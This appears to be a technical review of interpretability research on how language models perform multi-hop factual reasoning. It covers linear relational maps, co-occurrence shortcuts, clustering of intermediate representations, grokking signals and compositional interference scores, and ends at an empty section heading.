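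In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested a linear map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. The map gave the right answer for 12 of them. It still gave 12 right answers when they replaced the part that depends on the country, β*Ws*, with the same part of the map for largest cities, but it gave none with the constant *b* alone. The constant seems to determine which question the model is answering, but the fact has to come from the country's own vector.

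### Linearity and the frequency of facts in training text

Merullo and colleagues tested whether models represent a relation linearly because they have seen its facts often. For about two dozen factual relations, they counted how often subject and answer appeared together in the training text. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, this meant searching about two trillion tokens. To measure linearity, they used the linear map in reverse to edit hidden states, and recorded how often the edits changed the model's answer as intended. For example, they edited the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model should say he plays the guitar.

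The success rate correlated with the average co-occurrence count at r = 0.82, and less strongly with how often the subject appeared (0.66) or the answer appeared (0.59). The edits nearly always worked above a threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo, regardless of when in training a model reached it. But models can also recall facts without representing them linearly. The larger OLMo named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, while only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

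Newer results suggest a weaker link. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. They used a different model and a different measure of linearity, and they correlated rankings instead of raw values, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They also tested a score that used neither co-occurrence counts nor the relation itself, and it correlated better with faithfulness, at 0.74. To compute it, they gave the model a neutral prompt of the form "Miles Davis is known for", estimated which tokens the subject's hidden state would promote, and checked how high the answer ranked. In six other models, the score correlated with faithfulness at 0.43 to 0.69. Their explanation is that a relation looks linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's representation. Frequent co-occurrence would be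 one way to make it prominent.

The exceptions they found support the worry that similar answers inflate such scores. Linear maps did better than predicted for relations in which many subjects share a few answers, such as the continent of a landmark. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" in 54 of 91 cases, which a map can match without using any information about the person. US presidents' birth years at first scored perfectly because both the model and the map were predicting the space before the number, and the corrected score was 0.74.

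None of these studies tested a two-hop task. Applying their results to one means assuming that a model can treat "birth year of the film's director" as a single relation if films and years appear together often enough in its training data. This would fit the pattern that Khandelwal and Pavlick found. Texts about *Cape Fear* may well mention Martin Scorsese's birth year, while few texts contain both "bogus" and "auténtico". They did not count co-occurrences, but this could be done for two of their five models, which are from the OLMo family and have public training data.

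An auditor could not safely infer what a model has seen from its linear structure. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate frequencies from measures of linearity. Its estimates of an answer's frequency were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. But a shortcut depends on how often the subject and answer appear together, and for that the regression barely beat guessing the average.

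### Questions whose two ends never met in training

One can also look for shortcuts in the data, without measuring any geometry. Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every two-hop question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any document. They also removed questions that a model could answer with the first entity blanked out, since it might be guessing a popular answer. They then took the remaining questions for which a model knew both single hops and counted how many it answered correctly without writing out any steps.

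Accuracy depended heavily on the intermediate. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o answered 84.5% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year of someone's birth, they answered 5.7% and 6.7% correctly. The country figures come from only 166 of the dataset's 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries more often appear together or already combined in training data. Both models are from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scores much higher on newer chained questions, including some where the intermediate is a year, which suggests that this weakness has eased.

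These tasks barely overlap with the ones that show offsets. Only the questions about the founder or founding year of a person's university appear in both studies, and Llama 3 3B answered too few of those correctly for Khandelwal and Pavlick to label its strategy. Years are also used differently, as answers in the book and film tasks and as intermediates in the Nobel Prize questions.

Many of the offset study's factual questions would probably fail the co-occurrence test. Yang and colleagues checked an older dataset about celebrities and found that 85% of its questions had both ends in at least one document of a single public corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, it was 100%. Landmarks and capitals are likely to be similar. But a model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because one exists. The good results with countries show that large models can compose through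 a country when no text links the two ends, so they might do the same for a landmark even if they have seen its capital mentioned nearby. In Mistral 7B, a patchscope also recovered the intermediate result more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

More recent benchmarks apply weaker filters or use artificial data. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) builds chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removes those in which the database directly links two entities that are not neighbors in the chain. With reasoning turned off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families could recall each individual fact but answered only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, all of the models answered every two-hop question correctly. But text may still mention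 the two ends of a chain together even if the database does not link them. One of the paper's examples asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, the kind of question that Khandelwal and Pavlick found models answering directly. Some of the correct answers from memory may therefore come from shortcuts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing 100,000 people and training small models on their biographies. They then asked the models two-hop questions, such as the birthday of a person's closest friend. For people who also had two-hop statements in the training text, the best GPT-2 model answered 76% of these questions correctly, and the best Llama-style model 78%. For people without such statements, accuracy was at most 2%, even in a setup where the models correctly answered 97% of the single-hop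 questions about them. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the extra text taught the models associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

Their results also indicate that co-occurrence alone isn't enough to produce a shortcut. Two-hop statements that left out the friend's name raised the GPT-2 models' accuracy to between 54% and 71%, depending on the statements' format, but accuracy stayed at 2% with statements that included the name. Both kinds of statement placed the person and the friend's details together, so counting co-occurrences wouldn't distinguish them.

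*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts and fitted a linear map from its fifth layer to its last. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions. By the fifth layer, the model has already retrieved the answer to a single-fact question and only needs to convert it into an output. On a two-hop question, it still has to combine the intermediate result with the second relation. A good linear fit thus indicates that little computation remains, but not whether this is because the model memorized the answer or because training arranged the vectors in a useful way.

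### Parallelograms in toy addition

Addition is a clear example of a task where the arrangement of representations is useful. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network that gives each number *i* a learned vector $E_i$. To add two numbers, it sums their vectors and passes the result to a decoder, which outputs the answer.

Suppose that *a* + *d* = *b* + *c* and that the network has learned both sums. The decoder must then give the same output for both:

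$$\text{Dec}(E_a + E_d) = \text{Dec}(E_b + E_c)$$

If we assume that the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, the inputs must be equal:

$$E_a + E_d = E_b + E_c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E_a - E_b = E_c - E_d$$

The four vectors form a parallelogram, and the offset from *b* to *a* equals the offset from *d* to *c*. For example, 6 + 8 = 5 + 9, so the offset from 5 to 6 equals the offset from 8 to 9. With enough such equations, every step of one becomes the same vector *v*, and the numbers lie evenly spaced on a line, $E_k = E_0 + kv$. (In modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, they can form a circle instead.)

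This geometry lets the network generalize. If it has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, it will also get 5 + 9 right without having seen it, because both pairs give the decoder the same input. Liu and colleagues used the parallelograms in a trained network to predict its accuracy on all sums, and their predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy. They also predicted how much training data the network needs. With the numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 different sums, and the theory implies that the line should start to form reliably once training includes about 40% of them, or 22, and trained networks showed the same transition.

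Equal offsets are a sign of a general rule here, since a network could memorize every sum separately without them. But this setup is unusually likely to produce them, because Liu and colleagues built vector addition into the network, so training only had to arrange the numbers along a line.

Even a perfect number line would not always produce the offset that Khandelwal and Pavlick measured. Their task of adding 100 and then doubling turns 1 into 202 and 2 into 204. On the line, these are shifts of 201 and 202 steps, so no single vector fits both exactly. The offset score can therefore be low even when the vectors are highly regular.

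### Turning many steps into one

In toy addition, the network is trained directly on each operation, but in a path-finding experiment the model has to relate points that never appeared together in training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. They trained transformers on every single edge, in both directions, and on complete paths to some of the endpoints. Then they gave the model the endpoint of a path that had never appeared as a whole in training and asked for the route from the center.

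The first move is the hardest, because picking the right branch normally means tracing the path back from the endpoint, edge by edge. If a model stored the edges as separate associations, it would have to chain one lookup for each edge in the path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning to do this without guidance on the intermediate steps should take time that grows exponentially with the length of the path. Yet the transformers learned the task, even on very large graphs.

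They attribute this to what they call geometric memory. In an ordinary lookup table, the vectors of different nodes are unrelated, and a separate matrix records which nodes are connected. In the trained models, nodes close together on the graph had similar vectors, even if they had never appeared in the same training example. The model could then choose the first move in a single comparison, by finding the neighbor of the center that best matches the endpoint.

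Some linear algebra shows how single edges can carry information about distant nodes. Let *A* be the matrix that has a 1 for every pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. It can be broken down into components with strengths $\lambda_i$ and directions $v_i$. Multiplying *A* by itself ℓ times counts the routes of ℓ steps between any two nodes, and it raises each strength to the same power:

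$$A = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top, \qquad A^{\ell} = \sum_i \lambda_i^{\ell} v_i v_i^\top$$

If one component is twice as strong as another in *A*, it is 32 times as strong after five steps. Vectors built mostly from the strongest components of the single-edge matrix therefore also reflect connections many steps long. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a simple two-layer model drifts toward these components during training. It is still unclear why deeper models do so too, since a lookup table would fit the training edges equally well and can be just as compact.

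On this account, the model uses direct computation, because it needs no intermediate nodes to choose the first move. But it can't have memorized the pair, because the endpoint and the first node on its path never appeared together in training. The co-occurrence filter of Yang and colleagues rules out memorized pairs but not direct computation, so such a question would pass the filter, and a correct answer would count as successful multi-hop reasoning. A search for intermediate results would classify the same answer as direct. So far, the evidence for this kind of memory comes from symbolic graphs, and results on implicit reasoning in natural language have been mixed.

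### When the answer is already in the vector

A theory of how models store facts makes the boundary between shortcut and structure even less clear. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer in which each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. A small network selects the attribute needed to answer the question. They prove that for *N* subjects and *R* relations, embeddings with $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions suffice, so the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

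Small transformers developed this structure in training. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the selecting network and replaced the subject embeddings with ones for an entirely new set of facts, and the model could recall the new facts without further training. The embeddings stored the facts, and the rest of the network had learned a general procedure for reading them. This may also explain why Hernandez and colleagues needed a matrix and not just a constant, since a matrix can filter out attributes irrelevant to the question.

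Ravfogel and colleagues construct two ways for a network to answer multi-hop questions in a single pass. The network can look up one hop after another, but its width must grow with the total number of facts. Alternatively, each subject's embedding can already contain the answers to all possible chains of relations. With ten relations, that means 100 answers for two hops and 1,000 for three. A model with limited space might therefore store the few two-hop answers that are prominent in its training text and compute the rest. This would fit Khandelwal and Pavlick's hypothesis about which operations a model treats as basic.

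Whether an offset is a bad sign depends on the task and on what you want to predict. In the two-hop tasks, a better offset from input to answer goes with weaker traces of an intermediate result. In toy addition, more equal offsets between inputs go with higher accuracy on new sums. These findings are compatible if regular geometry mainly indicates that the later layers have less left to do, since a model that does less when it gets the question has not necessarily memorized more. In the path-finding task, for example, training had already combined the edges before the model was asked about a path.

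In a single run, a model's answer is "compositional" if the model computes the intermediate result on the way and "direct" if it doesn't. This distinction does not fully match the one between "structured" and "shortcut", because a model can answer directly either from a memorized pair or from vectors whose arrangement extends to new pairs. These two cases cannot be distinguished by an offset score measured on familiar questions.

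Testing the model on unfamiliar pairs could help show whether an offset reflects memorized pairs or more general structure. One could take the tasks with the best offsets and keep only the questions that pass a co-occurrence filter. If accuracy drops sharply on these, the offset probably reflected memorized pairs. If the model still answers correctly, without a detectable intermediate result, its vectors probably contain structure that goes beyond the pairs it saw. The studies discussed here include both offset measurements and co-occurrence filters, but none of them combines the two.

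## Does clustering of intermediate results predict multi-step reasoning?

Cohesion measures how closely a model's hidden states cluster when they represent the same intermediate result in a two-hop question. Ye and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and found that cohesion rises as a model learns to answer new two-hop questions. The logit lens, by contrast, can read out the intermediate result well before the model can use it. But a tight cluster only indicates that the first hop works, and the model may still fail at the second. Low cohesion is therefore stronger evidence against multi-step reasoning than high cohesion is for it.

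### Three phases of learning

Ye and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 facts, 40,000 in total. Every entity and relation is a meaningless token, so the model can learn the facts only from its training data. That data included each fact individually, plus 273,600 two-hop questions with answers. These questions used only 95% of the facts, called combined facts here (in-distribution). The other 5%, the isolated facts (out-of-distribution), appeared only individually.

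An eight-layer GPT-2-style model went through three phases. In the first, it memorized the facts and the two-hop training questions but failed on new questions. In the second, it began to answer new questions that chain two combined facts. Researchers call such a delay between memorizing and generalizing "grokking". In the third, which took longer, it also answered questions whose first hop is an isolated fact. It never learned to answer questions whose second hop is an isolated fact, even though it knew that fact.

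The model seems to learn to use each fact as a second hop separately. When Ye and colleagues kept some combined facts out of the second position during training, the model failed on new questions that needed them there. Seeing the same facts in the first position did not help.

### Locating the intermediate result

To find where the model holds the intermediate result, Ye and colleagues used a form of activation patching they call cross-query semantic patching. Suppose one question asks for the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and another asks for the birthplace of the director of *Cape Fear*. The researcher copies a hidden state from the first question into the second. If that state holds the author, John Boyne, in a form the model can use, the output should change from New York to Dublin, Boyne's birthplace, which answers neither original question. In symbols,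 the first question is $(e_1, r_1, r_2)$, the second is $(e_5, r_6, r_7)$, and the patch succeeds only if the output is $r_7(r_1(e_1))$.

Patching worked mostly in the middle layers, at the token for the first relation ("author" in the example). Ye and colleagues took all their later measurements at that token, in layer 5. In the memorization phase, patching almost never worked at any layer or position. The model was already answering its two-hop training questions correctly by then, so it had probably memorized those answers. It seems to have switched from direct to compositional computation as it generalized.

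### Readable before it is used

The logit lens could usually identify the intermediate result at that same position in all three phases:

| Source of the intermediate result | Memorization | In-distribution generalization | Cross-distribution generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined facts | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Isolated facts | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

A model that can't yet reason in two steps therefore looks almost the same through the lens as one that can. This is partly because the experiment also trained the model on individual facts in the order entity, relation, answer, which rewarded it for naming the author right after "author". Two-hop questions share that hidden state, so high readability there mainly confirms that the model knows the first fact.

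This is still a problem for studies that label strategies by readability, as the offset study did. In the memorization phase, the model knows both hops, answers its two-hop training questions correctly and has a readable intermediate result. The offset study's rules would label most of those questions compositional, although patching gives no sign that the model uses the intermediate result. The error may be smaller in the offset study itself, because its prompts never mention the author, so the author's name is less likely to appear automatically.

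The opposite error is also possible. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the combined facts from training but kept the two-hop questions built from them. At first, the model could often name the intermediate result when asked for it directly, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. A researcher who searched such a model for the entity's name could miss the intermediate result and wrongly conclude that the computation was direct.

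Other work finds similar gaps between what researchers can read from a model and what the model uses. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that reuses the same weights in several layers. The model learned its training data in about 100,000 steps. The intermediate result consistently appeared for questions with isolated facts only after another 200,000 steps, and the model's answers to those questions stabilized only after a million steps.

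*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in pretrained language models, the final answer often becomes readable at the same time as the intermediate result or earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the model first finding the intermediate result (the author) and then using it to look up the final answer (the year). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe, a simple classifier that uses Gemma-2-9B's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of the model's outputs, while removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27%.

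### Measuring the cluster

Measuring cohesion doesn't require translating a hidden state into a word. Suppose three questions lead to the same author and produce the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is (2/3, 2/3). The cosine similarities with this average are 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so cohesion, the mean of the similarities, is 0.80. If further training moves the states to (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), the average points in the same direction, but the similarities become 0.95, 0.95 and 1, and cohesion rises to 0.97.

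The second score, OOD Alignment, takes the average *c* from the combined facts and compares it with the hidden states $h'_1, \dots, h'_m$ that isolated facts produce for the same entity:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(h'_j, c)$$

In the example, an isolated fact with the hidden state (1, −1) has an alignment of 0. If the state moves to (3, 1), the alignment becomes 0.89.

In the small model, cohesion rose with accuracy on new questions made of combined facts. Alignment began to rise later, along with accuracy on questions whose first hop is an isolated fact. Ye and colleagues also varied the share of isolated facts. Alignment and accuracy both rose when the share was 20%, but stayed low throughout training when it was 50% or 70%. This comparison is useful evidence because it includes models that never reached the third phase.

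The level of cohesion is harder to interpret than its rise. Each hidden state is part of the average it is compared with, so even three vectors at right angles to one another score 0.58. For *n* such vectors the score is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.23 for the 19 combined facts that lead to a typical entity in this dataset. Alignment doesn't have this bias. But neither score measures whether the clusters for different entities are separate, so a model whose hidden states all pointed the same way would score 1 on both.

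*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a replication in nearly the same setup, tested whether the model treats clustered states as interchangeable. It replaced the hidden state for the intermediate result in a two-hop question with one from a different fact about the same entity, and checked whether the answer stayed correct. Answers began to stay correct with states from combined facts as the model entered the second phase, and with states from isolated facts as it entered the third. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers worse, so the model depended on that state.

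### Why a tight cluster is not enough

Ye and colleagues argue that clustering is necessary for generalization but not sufficient, because a model must both represent the author consistently and get from that representation to the birth year. Their small model learned both at about the same time, so cohesion looked like a direct measure of reasoning. When they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, cohesion settled early and accuracy followed later. They report the same delay for three-hop questions, but their detailed account of that experiment describes cohesion and accuracy as rising together, so the evidence for a delay is clearer in the larger model.

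Alignment tracked accuracy more closely, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where both fluctuated widely. By the third phase, the model has already learned the second hops these questions need. It only has to represent the intermediate result in the usual form, which is what alignment measures.

The small model also shows the limits of cohesion without any delay. Two questions can lead to the same author through the same combined fact, but one needs a combined fact for its second hop and the other needs an isolated one. The hidden state for the author is identical in both cases, so the cohesion score is too. Yet the fully trained model answers the first question and fails the second.

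According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, this happens because the upper layers learn from individual facts only how to output answers, not how to look them up. Making the upper four layers share weights with the lower four let the model apply the same lookup twice, which raised accuracy from near chance to 97% on questions with an isolated second hop and 84% on those with two isolated hops.

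The change also made the hidden states of intermediate results more similar to those of inputs. The cosine similarity between the author's hidden state as an intermediate result and as an input was 0.81 in the modified model and about 0 in the standard one. This similarity might predict success on the second hop better than cohesion does, but two models are too few to test that.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a model to combine isolated facts without changing its architecture. They added a second copy of every fact to the training data, with a placeholder token that shifted the fact to the position of a second hop. This worked only if the combined facts also appeared in the new format. So whether a model can use a well-formed intermediate result depends on details of its training data that cohesion at the first hop doesn't capture.

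The claim that clustering is necessary also needs qualifying. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples in which the model repeats each intermediate entity. Even a one-layer model then answered new two-hop questions, because training had linked the first entity directly to the answer. This model only adds up token vectors and converts the sum into scores, so it has no middle layer in which to compute an intermediate result.

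He and colleagues found a similar effect, which they call "fake grokking", in a larger network. When trained on certain extra questions, their model reached high accuracy without a readable intermediate result, but it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. They did not measure clustering. A model can get two-hop questions right without clustering, though clustering may well be necessary for compositional computation.

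### What one checkpoint reveals

If cohesion at a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is close to what unrelated vectors would produce, an observer can expect the model to fail on new combinations and to answer familiar ones from memory. High cohesion supports only a weaker forecast, that the model may be able to answer new questions, now or after more training, if it has also learned the second hops. Nobody has published a threshold that separates low cohesion from high.

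In the small model, cohesion also gives little advance notice because accuracy rises at the same time. An observer could learn as much by testing the model on a few new two-hop questions. Cohesion gives more notice in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one run is not enough to estimate the usual delay.

The observer also has to know where to measure. Ye and colleagues chose layer 5 by patching models that could already generalize, which isn't possible for a model that has only memorized. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that the relevant layer stays the same after early memorization, so a layer chosen on one model might work for others of the same design. No one has shown that measuring at a single layer and position would be enough for a commercial model trained on ordinary text.

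### Early signs of grokking

Advance notice would be especially valuable for grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a model with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalize or may never generalize, and that the usual training statistics do not distinguish the two cases.

In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a small network on modular addition with the numbers 0 to 52 and plotted the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every two numbers. The plot looked random at first. Faint diagonal bands appeared after 300 passes through the training data, when the network had just memorized its examples, and became clearer after 450, as test accuracy began to rise. A diagonal band means that similarity depends on the difference between two numbers, so 5 and 8 are about as similar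 as 20 and 23. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the bands never formed and grokking did not occur.

This suggests that the network needs the geometry to generalize. The geometry is less impressive as a forecast, because using it means judging a picture by eye, and the bands became clearer at the same time as the rise they were supposed to predict.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, instead divided the average squared distance between the centers of different classes by the average squared distance of examples from their own center. Unlike cohesion, this ratio rises only if clusters become farther apart relative to their width. Golwala flagged a run when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the flag came an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, and always at least 500 steps before.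 The runs took between 4,200 and 5,900 steps to reach that accuracy.

The flag did not indicate how soon the model would generalize. In a separate test with five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%. The lead also disappeared when Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the possible examples instead of 30%. The ratio requires labeled test examples, which an observer could use to measure accuracy directly.

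Other signs appear much earlier. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) recorded when the effective dimension of a network's deepest hidden layer fell to half its initial value. In modular addition, this took 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking took 250,000 to 500,000. The drop came first in every run, but grokking could have taken anywhere from ten to more than thirty times as many steps.

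A forecast's reliability also depends on how often a sign appears in models that never generalize. These studies provide little evidence on this because they mostly follow networks that do generalize. In the closest case, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value for 500 steps when the flag appeared. Two of three runs then failed to generalize within the 20,000 steps allowed, so clusters can form without generalization following soon after.

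### The same fact in two languages

The best numerical results for clustering come from a task with only one hop. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why models sometimes know a fact in one language but not in another. They trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on the birth and death details of invented people, written in two invented languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. Every model recalled more than 99% of facts in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

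Their language unification score compares the hidden states *X* for a fact in one language with the hidden states *Y* for the same fact in the other:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

Here "sim" is the average cosine similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over facts. If different phrasings of a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.67. Because it compares two similarities from the same model, the score is less sensitive to anisotropy than cohesion is.

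Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Blum and colleagues also used it to choose among 110 runs with different data mixes. The chosen models were about as good as those chosen with a small cross-language test set, although the score used only training examples. Models that later transferred poorly began to group sentences by language instead of meaning early in training.

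Part of the correlation probably reflects the data mix. The share of facts that appeared in both languages also correlated strongly with accuracy, so a developer who knows that share could make a similar forecast without looking inside the model. Other experiments kept this share fixed and varied the data in other ways. For example, transfer was worse when one language used capital letters and the other lowercase, which made the languages easier to tell apart.

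An untrained model gets a good score, about 1, because its hidden states differ no more between languages than within one. To choose checkpoints, Blum and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by accuracy within a language, so that a model could score well only if it had learned the facts. They caution that their results may not extend to multi-hop questions, where a model must also use what it has represented.

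## Do the angles between two concepts predict whether a model can combine them?

The angles are a modest predictor. Lu and colleagues found that a language model is more likely to get a question wrong if the vectors for the concepts the question combines point in similar directions. They took those vectors from simpler prompts about one concept at a time, so they could rank combinations by how likely the model was to fail before running it on them. They call this goal adversarial concept search. Their ranking beat guessing in nearly every test, but it is too imprecise to identify which individual questions a model will fail.

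### Why overlapping directions could cause errors

The method builds on superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) count features as in superposition if each overlaps with at least one other and a decoder can still recover them all almost exactly.

Recovery is possible because only a few features are active at once. A sentence about the Olympics doesn't need the features for cooking or chemistry. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that under this condition a vector can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions without losing information, provided there is no noise.

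To see why noise matters, suppose two concepts have vectors of length 1, and a later layer checks for the second concept by taking the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. If only the first concept is active, the result should be 0. With a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the two, it is 0.1. With a similarity of 0.6, it is 0.6, more than half of what the second concept itself would produce. A better decoder can correct for the overlap, but the correction amplifies any noise. For two vectors with cosine *c*, least-squares decoding multiplies the typical error by

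$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

This factor is about 1.005 for a cosine of 0.1 and 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6.

Lu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of a decoder that deviates slightly from the ideal one. For two active features, the part of the limit that depends on their angle is proportional to $\sqrt{1+|c|}$, which is 1.05 and 1.26 in the two cases. *When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* derives a similar limit for errors on new combinations, which rises with the information shared between the parts of a hidden state that encode words and those that encode relations. These limits make it plausible that overlap causes errors, but a higher limit doesn't imply that real models make more mistakes when concepts overlap.

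### The score for a pair of concepts

For a pair of concepts, compositional interference is half the absolute cosine, so a pair with cosine 0.1 scores 0.05 and a pair with cosine 0.6 scores 0.30. The formula leaves out each vector's similarity with itself, which is always 1. Including it would raise the two scores to 0.55 and 0.80. Pairs would keep the same order, but they would gain more than larger sets because the formula divides by the number of vectors.

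Even without self-similarity, the score depends somewhat on how many concepts a question combines. Three vectors that all have a cosine of 0.6 with one another score 0.40, compared with 0.30 for two. A longer command can therefore look riskier than a shorter one with the same angles.

### Small models and artificial commands

Lu and colleagues first tested the score on SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump twice", for which the correct output is two jumps. They trained 24 small transformers, with hidden states of 8 to 64 dimensions, on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands. Each model was trained on 100,000 examples, so commands were repeated more often when coverage was lower. Accuracy on new commands rose with coverage, from 17% to 96% in the smallest models and from 79% to 99.9% in the largest.

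The vector for "jump" was the average of the hidden states at that word across the training commands containing it. The vectors clustered by function at low coverage, with actions such as "jump" apart from operators such as "twice", and spread out more evenly at higher coverage.

Interference predicted failures significantly better than guessing in every model with an accuracy between 20% and 99%, which was about half of the models. The others had too few successes or too few failures for a reliable test. Lu and colleagues report that neither command length nor training statistics such as co-occurrence explain the result. Overlap probably doesn't explain every error. On short commands, for example, a model may miscount and produce three jumps for "jump twice".

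### Two-hop questions and facts in other languages

The second test used 26 two-hop tasks, some from Khandelwal and Pavlick and some new, such as doubling an artist's birth year. For each question, Lu and colleagues compared the hidden states at the last token of its two component questions. They kept a question only if the model answered both parts correctly, so any remaining errors came from combining them. They then grouped the questions into bins by interference. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between a bin's interference and its accuracy was −0.855.

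In the third test, the two concepts were a fact and a language. Earlier research suggests that a model often handles a question in Spanish by converting it into a form shared between languages, retrieving the answer and then translating the answer into Spanish. Lu and colleagues took the vector for a fact from an English prompt such as "the capital of Spain is". To represent Spanish, they ran the model on 1,200 Spanish passages and kept the directions along which its hidden states varied most.

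Those directions are at right angles to one another, so only their overlap with the fact contributes to the score. For a fact vector *q* and *m* language directions $b_1, \dots, b_m$, the formula reduces to

$$CI = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\cos(q, b_j)|$$

This score measures how widely the overlap spreads across the language's directions, as well as the angle between the fact and the language. Suppose a language has four directions. A fact vector that lies along one of them scores 0.2, and one that lies equally along all four scores 0.4, although both lie entirely within the language's subspace.

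### How well the score predicts single questions

Correlations across bins overstate how well the method predicts single questions. If ten equal bins had accuracies of 10%, 12%, 14% and so on up to 28%, the correlation between a bin's rank and its accuracy would be perfect. But the correlation between a question's bin rank and whether the model answers it correctly would be only about 0.15, because every bin would contain mostly wrong answers and some correct ones.

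The real data show the same contrast. For individual two-hop questions in Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between interference and correctness was −0.21, so interference accounted for about 4% of the variation in correctness. For facts in other languages, the correlation ranged from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch.

PR-AUC is a better guide to practical value. The last column of the table shows where the score falls between guessing (0%) and a perfect ranking (100%).

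| Test | Model | PR-AUC from guessing | PR-AUC from interference | Progress toward a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | 41% |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | 23% |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | 24% |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 | 26% |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 | 20% |
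| Facts in Chinese | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.587 | 0.650 | 15% |
| Facts in Japanese | Llama 2 7B | 0.398 | 0.412 | 2% |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 | −1% |

In Llama 3.2 3B, interference beat guessing in all ten languages, by between 0.059 (Korean) and 0.200 (Dutch). In the other two models, it beat guessing in 19 of 20 model-language combinations, and 18 of those gains were statistically significant. The last rows of the table show the two exceptions.

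Guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though. The two-hop tasks differ widely in difficulty, so an auditor could beat it by trying a few questions from each task and ranking the remaining questions by how well the model did on their task. Lu and colleagues found that the trend persists within groups of similar questions, which suggests that interference does more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But a version of the score that compares whole tasks was less reliable. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.61 in Llama 3.2 3B and was not statistically significant in OLMo 7B or Qwen2.5 14B.

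### Centering, layers and validation data

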